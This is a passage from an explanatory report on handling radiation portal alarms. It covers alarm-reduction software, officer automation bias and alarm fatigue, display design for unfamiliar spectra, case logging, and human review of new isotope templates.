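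Most alarms set off by people come from those who have recently had a treatment or scan with a radioactive drug, according to UNRIC, the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, which gives no percentage. Technetium-99m made up about 60% of the labelled anomalies in Northern Virginia, but that figure reflects only the material that passed the roadside detectors there, so it does not apply to an airport or a cargo terminal.

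These proportions make it hard to judge how carefully officers work. An officer who called every cargo alarm natural without looking at the spectrum would be right more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on routine alarms is therefore almost useless for predicting how an officer would handle an unfamiliar source.

### What software has done to the workload

Some of the largest published savings came from adjusting the alarm settings of existing portals, without machine learning. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) describes how analysts chose new settings for each portal based on its characteristics and usual cargo. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings. The change prevented more than 230,000 alarms and saved 57,000 hours of processing a year, or about 15 minutes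 per alarm.

At that rate, the 100 or so false flags in the previous section's checkpoint example would take about 25 hours of officers' time.

Machine learning has since reduced alarms further. The Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation (ERNIE) software, associated with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, helps portal monitors distinguish harmless cargo from threats. By 2022, CBP had added it to at least 60 portal monitors at seaports. CBP officials told GAO that it had reduced nuisance alarms tenfold at one port and that they planned to extend it to land borders.

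Officers also use simpler tools, such as the IAEA's TRACE app, which lists naturally radioactive goods and their typical radiation so that officers can check whether an alarm fits the declared cargo. At the Port of Colombo in Sri Lanka, the IAEA project that supported the app reduced the time and effort spent assessing alarms by 33%. This saved three person-years of work annually for customs officers alone. The project included other activities, so the app may not account for the whole reduction.

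New equipment does not always reduce the work of handling alarms. A Department of Homeland Security analysis had predicted that replacement portals would cut nuisance alarms by up to 99%, but CBP officials told GAO that the new portals produced more alarms in recent tests than the old ones did. They estimated that the higher rate would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning per portal per day, which would total 108 to 144 hours a day across the 216 portals then planned. Officials hoped that machine learning could reduce the rate after installation, but did not know how long that would take.

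All these figures measure alarms or working time, not how often the software missed a source. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says its new settings also improved detection, but its announcement gives no detection rates. The figures also come mostly from familiar cargo. ERNIE's results at one port are good evidence that software can recognize ordinary tiles and fertilizer, but they don't show how the software responds to an isotope missing from its training data.

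### Deferring to the label and ignoring the flag

A flagged spectrum exposes an officer to automation bias (accepting a computer's answer without checking it properly) and alarm fatigue (responding less carefully after many harmless alarms). The officer may accept the label "technetium-99m" because the software is usually right, and dismiss the flag because most flags turn out to be false.

No published experiment seems to have measured either effect with out-of-distribution flags on gamma spectra. A related commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticizes the Department of Homeland Security for classifying some AI systems as having no effect on people's rights because a human reviews the output. It argues that this safeguard is weakened by people's well-documented tendency to defer to automated outputs.

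The criticism concerns immigration and law enforcement, so it is unclear how well it applies to radiation screening. An officer at a radiation checkpoint has the advantage of being able to check the software's result with a second detector within minutes. That advantage is lost if the officer takes no second measurement, or if the second detector runs the same software and makes the same mistake.

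Developers could measure the problem directly by randomly assigning each officer one of two displays and showing them recorded spectra from known sources, some with a wrong label and a flag. The main result would be how often officers accept the wrong label. The trial would need about 200 wrong-label cases per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 20% to 10%. It would need more if each officer judged several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

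Such a trial could still underestimate alarm fatigue. Officers who know that a tenth of the cases are wrong will look more carefully than officers who see one real problem in years. A better test would mix cases with known answers into routine work at a realistic rate, with safeguards to stop anyone mistaking an exercise for an emergency. The IAEA already recommends joint exercises for officers and experts, and mentions simulated alarm data as one way to run them.

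### What the display should show

The display can make it easier to question the software. Van Omen and Morrow argue that much of the criticism of machine learning in radiation detection comes from the lack of explanations for users. They say human analysts look for the combination of source signatures that best explains a measurement. A reconstruction shows the network's answer in the same form, so an analyst can check it without understanding the network.

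The most useful plot shows the measured spectrum with the reconstruction drawn over it. If the software has subtracted background, it should add the estimate back for display, so that both curves show counts the detector could have recorded. A second plot below can show the residual divided by the expected noise, with the worst-fitting energies marked. These marks give the analyst something specific to check, such as unexplained counts near 511 keV, which a divergence score of 0.06 does not.

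Reviewers need to see the number of counts alongside the mismatch, because two graphs scaled to the same height could make strong and weak evidence look alike. Suppose the reconstruction predicts 60 counts around 511 keV and the detector records 140. The excess is about ten times the expected fluctuation, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. With a twentieth of the measuring time, the same source would give about seven counts where the reconstruction predicts three. Chance alone produces seven or more in about one spectrum in 30. If the software checks 15 energy regions with similar expected counts, about 40% of familiar spectra will have at least one excess that large.

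The display should recommend counting for longer after the short measurement, and using a better detector or consulting an expert after the long one. A checkpoint officer may need only that recommendation and a plain reason for it, but the remote expert needs the graphs and the original data.

The display should also keep "unfamiliar" separate from "dangerous". Sayre and colleagues describe their detector's alarm as a sign that there is more to investigate, and leave identifying hazardous material to a later step. A patient treated with a new medical isotope can produce an unfamiliar spectrum but pose little danger to the officer, while a damaged industrial caesium-137 source can be very dangerous even though classifiers recognise its spectrum.

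Danger to people nearby depends on the dose rate, which an instrument can measure without identifying the isotope. The IAEA gives 100 microsieverts per hour at one metre from an object as a sign of a possible radiological emergency. That is roughly 300 to 3,000 times the natural background levels the IAEA cites. A reading that high calls for immediate protective action whether or not the software has flagged the spectrum, so the dose rate needs its own place on the screen. Officers determine the source's legal status separately, using documents and a national register of sources.

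A single traffic-light display would mix these questions together. According to UNRIC, the IAEA's app for alarms set off by people combines a brief interview with a radiation measurement and draws on a catalogue of 70 radioactive drugs. It then returns red, yellow or green, which suits the narrow question of whether a medical procedure explains the alarm. If an out-of-distribution flag used the same red light, officers would see it mostly for harmless new isotopes and drifting detectors, and might pay less attention when red signalled a real hazard. A neutral label such as "does not match known spectra" would avoid this.

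The operator's screen should also show the detector's condition, because faults can raise flags too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* describes a new portal design with built-in diagnostics that monitor the equipment's condition. If the screen shows the diagnostic results, the operator can tell when to call maintenance instead of an expert.

Remote experts should see the measured spectrum first, and the software's label only after they have recorded a first opinion, so that their judgment is independent of the software's. An expert who first sees "caesium-137, 99%" may look for evidence of caesium and stop there. Delaying the label this way would be harder to justify for a front-line officer with a queue of vehicles, so the officer's screen can follow the previous section's rule and withhold the label.

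### Recording how each case ended

No one can tell how well flagging works in the field unless someone records what caused each flag. The log should keep the original spectrum, the software version, the label, the flag's score, the officer's actions, the final explanation and the evidence for it, such as a hospital letter or a measurement with a germanium detector. Without that evidence, an officer could copy the software's label into the log as the explanation, and a wrong label would look confirmed.

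Some operators already collect part of this information. In *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, Kuhn, Peña and colleagues (2023) analyse sensor data and operators' entries from more than 15 seaports, airports and border crossings. They use the results to improve training and look for ways to reduce the burden on operators. The same records could show whether one checkpoint clears flagged cases much faster than others, which might mean its operators are better trained or check less carefully.

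The IAEA suggests that experts periodically review closed alarms to improve the initial assessment. This review should include some unflagged alarms, because experts who look only at flagged spectra can count false flags but can't find the spectra that should have been flagged. As in the tests before deployment, finding no misses among 300 unflagged alarms would show that fewer than 1% of unflagged alarms are misses. The sample has to be random, because officers tend to refer the cases that already look strange to them.

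Some cases will never have a certain answer. A vehicle may leave before anyone can take a longer measurement, or two experts may disagree. The log should mark these cases "unresolved", because forcing them into one of the IAEA's three types would make later users too certain of the classification.

### Adding confirmed cases to the template library

Experts can use confirmed cases to extend the software's list of known sources. If hospitals near a checkpoint start using a new isotope, the first few patients may trigger flags. Once experts have established the cause, they can add a template for the isotope, and the software will then identify it in later patients instead of flagging them. The IAEA recommends keeping a library of spectra from common medical and natural sources for this purpose, and notes that automated processing with artificial intelligence can also use it.

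A spectrum from a single case may be too noisy to use as a template. Suppose an encounter gives 1,000 source counts and 3,000 background counts, spread over 256 channels. After experts subtract a well-known average background, an average channel has about four source counts and noise of about the same size. A template made from this spectrum would contain peaks that are only chance fluctuations. Combining 100 similar encounters would reduce the noise to about a tenth of the signal. If a calibration source is available, a long measurement of it would be easier.

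The library also needs to record the conditions of each measurement. The IAEA asks for detailed information on the source and its surroundings, and notes that some libraries may apply only to particular detector configurations. For example, using a germanium template on sodium iodide spectra would itself cause flags.

Each entry should name the isotope and separately record any judgment about whether the case was innocent. A licensed shipment of caesium-137 is innocent, but a lost source of the same isotope can have the same spectrum. If the software learned from the shipment to treat that spectrum as harmless, it could clear the lost source.

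A person should approve each template added to the library because it changes how the system analyzes every later spectrum. A wrong template can suppress correct flags for as long as it stays in the library, whereas a false flag takes up some time only once. Adaptive background software already poses a similar risk when it learns a persistent source as background. Before approving a template, the reviewer can check whether the evidence identifies the isotope, whether the spectrum includes a second source, and whether the template duplicates an existing one.

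The reviewer should be a spectroscopist other than the person who resolved the case, who could easily repeat an earlier mistake. Before approving the template, the reviewer can rerun the logged cases with it and list every flag that disappears. If the template is for a new medical isotope, most of those flags should come from patients who received it. If an unresolved industrial source also loses its flag, the template is matching spectra it should not, and the reviewer can reject it or ask for a better measurement.
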